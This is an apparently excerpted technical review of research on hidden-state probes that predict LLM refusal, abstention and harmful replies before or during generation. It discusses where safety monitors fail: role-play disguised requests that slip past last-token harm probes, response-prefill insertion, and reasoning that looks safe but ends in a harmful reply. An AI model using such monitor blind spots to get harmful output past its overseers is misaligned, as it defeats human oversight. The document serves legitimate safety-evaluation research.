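The best layer for a probe depends on the token position, so each position needs its own layer search. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the best layer for medical questions was typically nine layers from the end at the last prompt token and three from the end at the second-last response token. A study that picks the best layer for the response and reuses it on the prompt puts the pre-generation probe at a disadvantage. A poor choice of layer can lower performance considerably. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained last-token probes to tell true statements from false ones on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the network, and reading the last layer instead lowered the AUROC by 0.018 to 0.085.

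The search for the best layer and token position has to use validation data. Reporting the layer with the highest test score inflates accuracy through luck, and *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation grows with the number of options, which is usually larger for response-token probes. With one prompt position, nine response positions and 30 layers, selecting on test scores gives the response-token probe 270 chances at a lucky score and the pre-generation probe 30. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one of ten probes reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but its median across all four was 0.485.

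Choosing a probe's settings on validation data keeps that choice from biasing the test score, but the score is still unreliable if the test set is tiny. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues chose settings with a validation AUROC of 0.761, but the AUROC on the 30 test problems was 0.286. The model solved about 96% of such problems, so the test set probably contained only one or two failures. Where data are scarce, *Why2Speak* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which rotates the test portion through the dataset and picks the layer using only the remaining data each time.

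The two probes should also use the same kind of classifier and the same number of labeled responses. Wu and Wei compared a probe on the last token with one that learned a weight for each of the last 64 tokens. On the same task with Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe was ahead by 0.057 with 100 labels and behind by 0.040 with 10,000. A response-token probe with learned weights may therefore score lower than the other probe in a small study and higher in a large one. Testing both at several training sizes shows which case applies.

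Counting rows instead of responses overstates the amount of training data. A probe trained on every token of 1,000 responses may have 100,000 rows, but it has only 1,000 labels. Using a more complex classifier seems less important, at least for single tokens and large datasets. With a million labels, replacing Wu and Wei's linear probe with a small neural network lowered AUROC by 0.001 on average.

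### Text baselines at the same position

A text baseline shows whether the hidden states are needed for the prediction. For the pre-generation probe, Kazei trains a classifier on word frequencies in the question, adds simple features such as length and subject area, and credits the probe only with its margin over the strongest baseline. A text baseline can outperform the probe, as it did when Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would solve math problems with greedy decoding. The question's word count had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe.

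The baseline must be given exactly the text available to the model at the probed token. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four language models write 2,000 stories and trained probes at the end of each event to predict what kind of event would follow. Their baselines used the story cut at the same character, with the same split by story and the same fitting procedure. They represented the text with 3,072 numbers from a separate embedding model, to bring its size closer to that of the hidden states. For at least four events ahead, the probes did better than a guess based on how common each event type was. They beat both main text baselines only for the next event, by 0.041 to 0.090 in average precision, another measure of ranking. Without the matched baselines, the study would have seemed to show that hidden states can be used to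 predict further ahead than the text can.

A baseline given too little text makes the comparison misleading. In *Why2Speak*, a word-frequency classifier trained on the input text nearly matched the probe before the model reasoned but fell well behind afterwards. This shows that reasoning added information the prompt lacked. Testing whether the probe detects more than a reader could learn from the written reasoning requires a baseline that includes that reasoning.

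Giving each probe a matched baseline produces four scores instead of two. Suppose a probe rises from 0.80 before generation to 0.90 after it, while a text classifier rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Generation has made the behavior easier to predict, but the text classifier now does as well as the probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result on Gemma-3-12B, where a word-frequency classifier on the response was within 0.03 of the probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe led by 0.03 to 0.08.

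A probe can score above chance even on an untrained model, because the hidden states carry surface features of the text. *Confidently Wrong* trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights and got an AUROC of 0.625, so it compares its results with about 0.63 instead of 0.5.

### Answers and refusals in plain view

A response-token probe can score much higher than a pre-generation probe just by detecting an outcome the response has already stated. Suppose a test set has 250 refusals and 250 answers, and 200 of the refusals contain "I can't help" within the first 16 tokens while none of the answers do. A detector for that phrase ranks those 200 refusals above every answer and ties the other 50 with the answers, so its AUROC is 0.80 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.90. If the pre-generation probe scores 0.80, a response-token probe can gain 0.10 by learning only that phrase.

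Such a gain is useful to someone who wants to stop a response partway through, but it doesn't show that the model's hidden states hold information missing from the text. The first of two ways to detect this kind of gain is to remove the cases that give the label away. Without the 200 obvious refusals, the phrase detector falls to 0.5. The pre-generation probe must also be scored again on the remaining 300 cases, since the 50 refusals left may come from unusual prompts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a similar filter in a deception test where a hint pressures the model to change its answer. It drops questions where the response mentions the "answer key", because the phrase would identify the deceptive cases.

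The second way is to cut the text earlier and score again. For reasoning tasks, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) locate where the text first states the correct answer, a natural place to cut. If the gain vanishes when the text is cut before that point, the probe was probably reading the answer. If the gain shrinks gradually with earlier cuts, the evidence is spread through the response. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found the gradual pattern with a model that read other models' reasoning as text. Deleting every sentence that declared an answer did not remove the benefit, and further cuts from the end showed that the useful information was not concentrated there.

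Truncating texts in the wrong place can remove the difference a probe is meant to detect. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) compared pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply, but its probes read only the first 384 tokens. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, the texts differed only after that limit, so the probes received identical inputs. The scoring rule counted these pairs as errors, which lowered accuracy to 56.5%, compared with 61.5% on the pairs whose inputs did differ.

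### How certain the gain is

Even with every step done correctly, a small test set can produce a gain by chance. A common approximation gives the standard error of an AUROC A measured on n positive and n negative cases:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positive cases both outscore one negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one positive outscores two negatives. With A = 0.80 and n = 250, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, which gives a standard error of about 0.02.

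Suppose the response-token probe scores 0.83 and the pre-generation probe 0.80, each on its own test set of this size. The standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028, so the 95% interval on the gain of 0.03 runs from −0.025 to 0.085, which is compatible with both no gain and a large one. For the interval to exclude zero, each test set would need about 840 positive and 840 negative cases.

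Testing both probes on the same responses reduces the standard error of the gain in AUROC, because a response that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other. If each AUROC estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 and the two estimates have a correlation of r, the standard error of the gain is about 0.02 × √(2(1 − r)).

| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval for a gain of 0.03 |
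|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate test sets) | 0.028 | −0.025 to 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | −0.009 to 0.069 |
| 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.055 |

Researchers estimate the interval with a paired bootstrap. They randomly resample the test set, with repeats allowed, compute both AUROCs on the new sample, and record the difference. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Each draw should select a whole prompt, or a whole group of related prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. Jung and colleagues resample whole stories for the same reason.

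Paired intervals can still be wide. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe beat a baseline built from the model's own uncertainty by 0.033 on 135 groups of test questions, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Testing at more positions does not solve this if the responses are the same. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) used 200 cases to predict whether a model's reasoning would reach a conclusion. Its probe beat a behavioral baseline at eight of nine token counts, by 0.035 on average. But at 50 tokens, where the probe's lead was largest, its AUROC was 0.615 with a spread of 0.066 across the five test portions. The nine comparisons use the same 200 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than nine independent comparisons would be.

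This bootstrap also keeps the trained probes fixed, so it does not capture the variation from training them on different examples. Retraining both probes on several random splits, each grouped by prompt, shows how large that variation is.

The interval matters most when the measured gain is close to zero. A gain of 0.01 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.09 doesn't show that a behavior is settled, because a response-token probe might still be much better. If the researcher decided beforehand that gains under 0.03 are negligible, an interval from −0.01 to 0.02 does show that the two probes predict nearly equally well, which is one of the two conditions for calling a behavior settled.

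## Refusal

A chat model that refuses a request usually does so in its first few words, so refusal should be among the easiest behaviors to predict before the model writes anything. When requests are plainly worded and the model replies without reasoning first, a probe on the last prompt token predicts refusal almost perfectly. Prediction is harder when a model declines because it doesn't know the answer, and a probe on the prompt may be inaccurate when the model reasons before it replies.

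### Harmful, refused or unknown

Whether a prompt is harmful, whether a model refuses it, and whether the model says it doesn't know the answer are three different labels, and a probe trained on one can seem to predict another.

Harmfulness and refusal coincide often enough to confound comparisons between probes. Howard and colleagues ran 2,000 prompts from a public dataset, half harmful and half benign, through seven models with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B refused 756 of the harmful prompts and 60 of the benign ones. Predicting its refusals only from whether each prompt was harmful therefore gives an AUROC of 0.86, and the range across the seven models is 0.84 to 0.90. A refusal probe that scores 0.86 on prompts like these may have learned only to detect harmfulness.

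Some training sets contain no cases that could separate harm from refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used 100 harmful instructions that a model had refused and 100 harmless ones to find directions for refusal and compliance in the model's hidden states. A classifier fitted to such data could detect harm, refusal or both, and a high score on similar data wouldn't show which. Telling them apart requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

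Judge models also confuse refusing with being unable to answer. Howard and colleagues had three people label 50 replies that a panel of three judge models had already labeled. The panel disagreed with the majority of the people on five replies, all of which the panel had labeled refusals. Two of the five declined requests about things that don't exist, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records. The people followed a rule that saying a request is impossible is not a refusal. Kazei, by contrast, counts replies such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" as refusals. Kazei didn't test whether hidden states represent these refusals in the same way as refusals on safety grounds, so an AUROC for one kind is a poor guide to the other.

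### One step from the first word

A model's first word is computed from its state at the last prompt token, so a probe on that state should predict behaviors that begin in only a few ways, as refusal does. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of 100 harmful prompts in one of Howard and colleagues' tests, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Answers begin in many more ways. In *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue agents, the most likely first token for harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a way to detect refusal without a probe, by adding up the first-token probabilities of known refusal openings, which someone has to list by hand.

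In 2024, Qi and colleagues offered an explanation for this pattern. By Yamaguchi and colleagues' summary, they found that safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for its first few output tokens. If so, a refusal probe that reads response tokens should need no more than about five to reach its best score, and a probe on the last prompt token should score nearly as well. Qi and colleagues studied models that answer immediately, and Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that such findings don't carry over straightforwardly to reasoning models.

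Howard and colleagues built a classifier for each model to measure how well the last prompt token predicts refusal. They trained each classifier on 1,000 prompts and tested it on 500 others, with labels from a judge model that read the greedy replies. They also checked the replies separately by comparing their opening words with a list of refusal phrases.

| Model | AUROC at the last prompt token | Refusals the opening-words check missed, main test | Missed refusals the prompt probe recovered, 500 prompts |
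|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.993 | 20.3% | 17 of 44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.992 | 7.4% | 10 of 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.993 | 9.8% | 17 of 34 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.992 | 7.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.996 | 8.2% | 6 of 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.995 | 2.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 2.5% | not used |

A response-token probe could improve on an AUROC of 0.992 by at most 0.008. The scores are slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer and the classifier's settings on the same 500 prompts they used for scoring. The prompts were also undisguised requests. Even so, the scores are far above the 0.84 to 0.90 that predicting from harmfulness alone would give, so the classifiers must have picked up something closer to the model's own behavior.

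The last column shows that the prompt probe sometimes detects refusals that the check of the opening words misses. Most of the refusals the check missed opened with a deflection, pushback or wording outside the list. At a strict threshold, the prompt probe recovered 56 of 140 such refusals across six models and raised no false alarms. A probe on the opening tokens' hidden states might also have caught these refusals, so the table can't be read as a comparison of two probes.

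No published study appears to report AUROC for predicting refusal at both the last prompt token and the first few response tokens, using the same responses and labels. Howard and colleagues come closest, but they tested the opening of the reply only as text, not with a probe.

### Which prompt token to read for refusal

The size of any gain also depends on which prompt token the pre-generation score comes from. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that were answered and harmless requests that were refused. It uses hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template. At each position, it tests whether these requests fall closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or the cluster of answered harmless ones.

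Zhao and colleagues found that the model's states grouped by harm at the end of the request and by the model's coming behavior at the end of the template, which fits what Mishra and colleagues found across 15 models. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer were closer to refused harmful requests at the first position and to answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused shifted the opposite way. Zhao and colleagues had looked at these positions because deleting the template tokens after the request made models refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggests that the model computes part of its refusal while processing those few fixed tokens.

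Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by intervention. They followed a harmless request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They told a reader that they usually measure refusal by matching phrases, and that their refusal direction may mostly elicit refusal words. A probe along that direction would be better suited to predicting stock refusals than polite evasions.

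*EmoRSS* (2026), a study of needless refusals triggered by emotional language, compared AUROCs for probes at the end of the user's turn and at the last template token. It trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to distinguish refusal from compliance, and kept variants of the same request together when splitting the data. The end of the user's turn gave marginally higher AUROCs in the early layers. From layer 15 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen, the last template token gave higher AUROCs at every layer, and the gap widened with depth.

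Comparing a probe read at the end of the request with one read at the first response token tends to overstate the gain from reading generated tokens, because part of that gain would already be available at the template tokens between them, before the model writes anything.

The end of the request has another drawback. Requests end in different tokens, such as a period, a question mark or a word, and the hidden state reflects which one it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured prompts along a harm direction taken from that position. In 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the measurements, so they could not single out refusal. Reading the last template token avoids this problem. (Probes for harm also have trouble with disguised requests, which matters more for predicting harmful responses.)

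### What one to five response tokens can add

On plain requests under greedy decoding, reading the generated tokens can add almost nothing to a prediction of refusal made before the answer. Sampling leaves a little more room for improvement. Howard and colleagues took prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding and sampled replies at a temperature of 1.0. Between 94.0% and 99.7% of the replies were still refusals, depending on the model and dataset. For 3% to 17% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten sampled replies was a coherent non-refusal.

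Suppose 45% of the prompts in a test set have a refusal propensity of 0.99, another 45% have 0.01, and the remaining 10% have 0.5. The calculation from the section on ceilings gives a maximum AUROC of 0.985 for a probe read before generation. If a probe could predict every outcome from the first five tokens, the overall AUROC would rise by only 0.015, but the AUROC on the prompts with a propensity of 0.5 would rise from 0.5 to 1. A small overall gain can therefore accompany a large gain on borderline requests, and researchers who want to detect the larger gain need to score those requests separately.

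The first five tokens of a refusal usually suggest that the model will decline, even when they don't match a standard refusal phrase. Howard and colleagues found that only 31 of 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding began as if the model were complying, and 30 of those came from three of the seven models.

Higher temperatures change the wording of refusals much more than their number. For harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, the share of sampled replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1.0 to 47.3% at 2.0, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. A check for such phrases would miss many more refusals at the higher temperature, so the lead of a response-token probe over the check could grow even if the probe's accuracy stayed the same. A text classifier trained on replies sampled at the same temperature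 would be a fairer baseline.

### Questions the model can't answer

Kazei studied "I don't know" refusals in small models. The test set has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema: 143 on well-known facts, 153 on obscure facts, and 488 on events after the models' training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B answered with greedy decoding and reasoning mode off, then graded its own answers in a separate step. It gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. A second grader with web search agreed with these grades fairly well, with a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

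All 147 refusals were responses to questions about recent events, and nearly every such question includes a year. A classifier could therefore predict many refusals by detecting a year. Kazei addresses this by comparing each probe with text baselines and by repeating the test on only the questions about recent events.

The probes predict whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. At each layer, they read only the last prompt token, so their input includes none of the model's generated text. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose with depth to a peak AUROC of 0.944 at the last layer.

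| Model | Best layer | Accuracy above the strongest text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 2.2 points |

On the recent questions alone, Qwen's margin grew to 9.6 points, so the probe was using more than the year. Llama's margin is within the noise. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions it did not answer correctly, leaving the probe 12 wrong answers to train on. Kazei also reports the best of 29 layers, which adds a point or two by chance.

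In one experiment, replies that opened like refusals often went on to answer the question. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the last prompt token's hidden state along the refusal direction. With no push, 10% of the replies opened with a word typical of refusals, and none of the replies was a refusal. A strong push raised the share of such openings to 97%, but only 30% of the replies were refusals. In the rest, the model opened with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the hidden state had about the same effect.

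These figures give a rough estimate of how much one response token adds. All 30 natural refusals in the experiment opened with a typical refusal word, as did 3 of the 30 wrong answers. A detector that checked only the first word would have an AUROC of 0.95 on these 60 replies, about the same as the probe's 0.944 on the full set. Later words, which distinguish "As of my knowledge cutoff" from "As of 2024", could probably make up much of the remaining 0.05 needed for a perfect score. The estimate rests on one small model and few cases. The 0.05 still matters to anyone who uses the early reading to predict abstention, because it limits how many questions the prediction can cover reliably.

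### Models that reason before they refuse

In a reasoning model, the last prompt token comes just before the first word of the chain of thought, which usually has nothing to do with refusing. With Yamaguchi and colleagues' identity-theft prompt, the outcome was still undecided several words into the chain of thought. Two of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's openings began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how". One nearly always led the model to comply, while the other, which continued "to educate someone", had a mean compliance score of only 0.18. A probe on the first five response tokens would have read identical text in both cases.

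Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point where the outcome becomes fixed by cutting chains of thought after each sentence and sampling ten new continuations from every cut. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In the Llama-based model, the variation between continuations dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole chain. A response-token probe may therefore have to be read over a full sentence in the Llama-based model and over most of the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B.

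These prompts are not typical. For most prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance score varied little between replies, so a pre-generation probe could still predict much of the model's behavior. But low variation doesn't show that the prompt's hidden state already contains the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model could settle on refusal during its reasoning and still reach the same result every time.

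In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for refusal on the final token's last-layer state, using 256 examples of refused harmful prompts and answered ordinary ones, and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and fell abruptly at the few fixed tokens that close it. These models then often complied. Models with stronger safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

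The high scores are harder to interpret than the drop. Every refusal in the training data came from a harmful prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect harm, which would keep scores high throughout the reasoning because the prompt stays harmful. Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as evidence that the model recognizes the harm. They report average scores, so their results don't show whether the drop separates the harmful prompts a model answers from those it refuses.

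Two interventions suggest that the refusal score has some bearing on behavior. When Yin and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer at once, the score dropped less and the model refused more often. They also switched off the 3% of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that lowered the score most. This brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%.

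*Beyond a Single Direction*, which also used the Llama-based DeepSeek model, found that labeling refusals by matching stock phrases is less reliable for reasoning models. A reasoning model may also discuss declining in its chain of thought and then comply, so the label should come from the final reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues label refusals this way, using a judge that never sees the reasoning.

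For a weakly trained reasoning model, a probe on the prompt may correctly predict how the model would respond without thinking but be wrong about how it responds after thinking. The likely error is predicting a refusal when the model goes on to comply. An operator who relied on that prediction would let the request through, expecting the model to refuse. Running the probe again on the tokens that end the reasoning would catch the change before the user sees any of the answer.

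## Harmful responses

A harmful request produces a harmful response only if the model complies, so predicting the response requires recognizing the request and predicting whether the model will comply. Probes on the prompt recognize plainly worded harmful requests almost perfectly. Generated tokens mainly help predict compliance, and how much they help depends on whether the model reasons before answering and whether the test set includes harmless requests.

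### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

Harm labels apply to the prompt in some datasets and to the response in others, and papers often report results on both side by side. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a neural network probe to detect harm from Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer state at the last prompt token. Its F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that are flagged), was 99.1% on undisguised requests from WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak and AEGIS labels apply to the prompt, while the BeaverTails labels apply to an answer stored with the question. None of the labels describe Llama's own replies, so even the 99.1% doesn't show that the probe can predict the model's behavior.

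Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, treat the two problems separately. They write the chance of a harmful response as a product and train one probe for each factor:

Pr(harmful response) = Pr(harmful request) × Pr(compliance)

The harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 45 categories of unsafe instruction. GPT-4 rewrote each request as a safe sentence with the same structure, so that the probes couldn't rely on phrasing. For example, a request about poisoning a neighbor's dog became one about desserts for a party. Ordinary reading-comprehension questions brought the set to 11,000 prompts, which four models answered with greedy decoding.

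The models' compliance rates give a useful baseline. A detector that predicts a harmful response to every harmful request and to no harmless one, using no information about the model, would have perfect recall and precision equal to the compliance rate.

| Model | Harmful requests the model answered | F1 of a perfect harmful-request detector | Upper limit of the probes' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
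| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 83.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The third column is calculated from the second, assuming that the models complied equally often in the probes' test set. Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the probes' scores, and the last column gives the level at which it flattens out as the model writes more tokens. For Llama, the probes do far better than the imaginary detector, so they must predict much of the model's reaction. For Ministral, which answers most harmful requests, the two are 1.5 points apart. An F1 of about 90% is therefore good evidence that the probes predict behavior in Llama, but weak evidence that they do in Ministral.

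### What the first few tokens add

Han and colleagues also come closest to a matched comparison of probes before and after generation. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes at the last prompt token had an F1 above 85% when they read the last few layers. After three generated tokens, the two-part probe had an F1 above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and above 87% on the other models.

Most of the gain from 85% to 90% came from splitting the problem in two. At the last prompt token, a single probe trained directly on harmful responses scored 85.4%, and the two-part probe scored at least four points higher. The two-part probe was therefore already near 89%, and reading three generated tokens added one or two points.

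The compliance probe improved with each of the first few generated tokens, while the probe for harmful requests became much worse. The request is complete before the reply begins, so the reply only adds noise to a judgment about the request. Han and colleagues therefore read the harmful-request probe at the last prompt token and the compliance probe at the third generated token. Their full system, SafeSwitch, steers the model toward a refusal when the combined score exceeds 0.5. Reading five generated tokens instead of three improved it slightly or made it worse.

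Han and colleagues split their prompts 80/20 between training and testing, but they don't mention keeping each request on the same side as its rewritten version, which can bias a score in either direction. The probes did worst in the categories where the model complied most often, such as financial advice and promoting a religion. They missed a harmful request in a list of harmless ones and wrongly flagged a question about killing a mosquito.

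*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported much stronger results for a linear probe on the average hidden state of the first five generated tokens, but these shouldn't count as evidence of a gain. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's empirical results, including those for this probe, are not supported. The paper had reported an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 across seven models, on data like the probe's training data, and had reported that one token was enough.

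A later reading can still be necessary in the situation Mitra studied, where someone inserts text at the start of the model's response and the model continues from it. A probe at the last prompt token gives the same score with or without the inserted text, while a probe that reads later can at least respond to it.

### Disguised requests

A pre-generation probe can also miss harm that is already in the prompt. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested SafeSwitch-style probes at the last prompt token of three models. The probes, trained only on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, flagged 99.2% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of those in HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests.

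Doda then placed requests from SORRY-Bench inside templates that disguise them, for instance with role play. To check for false alarms, Doda used XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Disguised requests flagged | Same requests flagged when plainly worded | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 95.0% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 94.6% | 32.5% |
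| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 95.0% | 36.0% |

Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more disguised requests, but it would also flag more safe prompts. Making the probe larger didn't reliably improve detection. When Doda widened the probe's hidden layer from 64 to 1,024 units, detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

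Doda next looked for the signal earlier in the prompt. The original request appeared word for word in 87 of the 250 missed prompts for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo3. In all of these, the same probe gave a high score somewhere within the request. The highest scores averaged at least 0.95 on each model, while the scores at the last prompt token averaged less than 0.18.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because the probe gives at least one token a high score in almost any prompt. When Doda took the maximum score over all prompt tokens, the probe flagged every disguised request but also every safe XSTest prompt. On Llama, the average maximum was 0.998 both for the safe prompts and for the disguised requests within the harmful passage.

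A method that considers the whole sequence of prompt tokens gave better evidence. Doda compressed each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two simple sequence models (hidden Markov models), one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A new prompt's score is the difference in how well the two models account for its tokens, averaged over the length T:

s = (1/T) · [log p(harmful) − log p(harmless)]

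Doda set the alarm threshold using only the plain training prompts.

| Model | Disguised requests flagged | Last-token misses recovered | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

Detection rose and false alarms fell without any generated tokens. So if a response-token probe flagged 98% of the disguised requests on Llama, its 26-point gain over the last-token probe could come entirely from the prompt tokens.

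The last prompt token may also hold some of this information in a form that a probe trained on plain requests can't use. Doda compared the average state of the missed requests with that of harmless prompts and found that only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared difference lay along directions the probe reads. Training on some disguised requests might let a probe use the remaining directions, but Doda did not try this.

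Doda also didn't test harmless requests inside the same templates, so the sequence model may be partly detecting the disguise. All these results concern whether the prompt is harmful. If the model refuses a disguised request that the probe didn't flag, that counts as a miss, even though the probe would have been right about the response.

### Reading the prompt and the reasoning together

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used a model's prompt and chain of thought to predict whether its final reply would be harmful. They tested seven reasoning models: a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma 4. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labeled each final reply.

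Their probe passes the hidden state h of every token through a small network φ, which produces a shorter vector. It then keeps the largest value so far in each position of that vector:

u(t) = max over i ≤ t of φ(h(i))

The probe uses a linear classifier to score u(t) at every second layer, starting in the lower or middle part of the network, and combines the scores with a final set of learned weights. Repeating this at each token gives a curve that the researchers call a probe trajectory. The values in u(t) can only rise, but the score can still fall because the classifier gives some of them negative weights.

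They trained the probes on four kinds of data. The table shows the AUROC on the WildGuard test set, averaged over the seven models.

| Training data | Maximum over tokens | Average over tokens | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing conversations inside a fixed template about harmful content | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| The same, with the response but no prompt | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.533 |
| Existing conversations in the model's own chat format | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
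| The model's own reasoning, labeled by its actual reply | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.855 |
| Average of all four | 0.925 | 0.913 | 0.720 |

Pooling did better than the last token in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The maximum beat the last token by 0.205 overall, but by only 0.105 when the probes were trained on the model's own behavior, the kind of label this comparison needs. The pooled maximum also used a trained neural network. The average and last-token probes both used a simpler statistical classifier and still differed by 0.193 overall, so pooling accounts for most of the 0.205 gap.

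The pool covers both the prompt and the reasoning, so the difference between 0.925 and 0.720 compares two ways of reading the same text and does not measure how much generation adds. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report no AUROC for the prompt alone. The closest figures come from a test in which they cut the reasoning short and classified the trajectory up to that point by features such as its average, slope and final value.

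| Reasoning included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 0.888 |
| First 500 tokens | 0.938 |
| First 5% | 0.906 |
| First 50% | 0.931 |
| All of it | 0.944 |

The median chain of thought was 592 tokens long, so 5% of it is about 30 tokens. The prompt and those 30 tokens gave an AUROC of 0.906, and the rest of the reasoning added 0.038. The prompt probably accounts for most of the early score, because the test set mixes harmful and harmless requests, and harmless ones rarely lead to harmful replies.

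5% of the reasoning scored higher than 50 tokens, even though 5% is the shorter excerpt for most replies. The length of a 5% excerpt may reveal how long the full chain will be, which a live monitor can't know.

On average, the harm scores for safe and harmful replies began to diverge at the boundary between the prompt and the reasoning, where the score dropped clearly if the model went on to reply safely. Each plot stretches the prompt and the reasoning to a common length, so it is hard to see whether the drop starts in the closing template tokens or in the first words of the reasoning. If it starts in the template tokens, a pre-generation probe could detect it.

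Chrabąszcz and colleagues also asked three language models to predict the outcome from the text of the reasoning. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, well below those of the best probes. But the models were given only the chain of thought, while the probes also read the prompt. A text baseline given both the prompt and the chain of thought would show how much of the probes' advantage comes from hidden states.

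The pooled probes were much weaker when the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful, which is where a monitor would be most useful. The test set had 508 such cases. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe replies, the pooled probe caught 38.4% of them and the classifier that used the whole trajectory caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The template-trained probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.862 on the WildGuard test set but 0.307 on a second dataset, Aegis, where it ranked most pairs of harmful and safe examples in the wrong order. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802 on Aegis without training on it.

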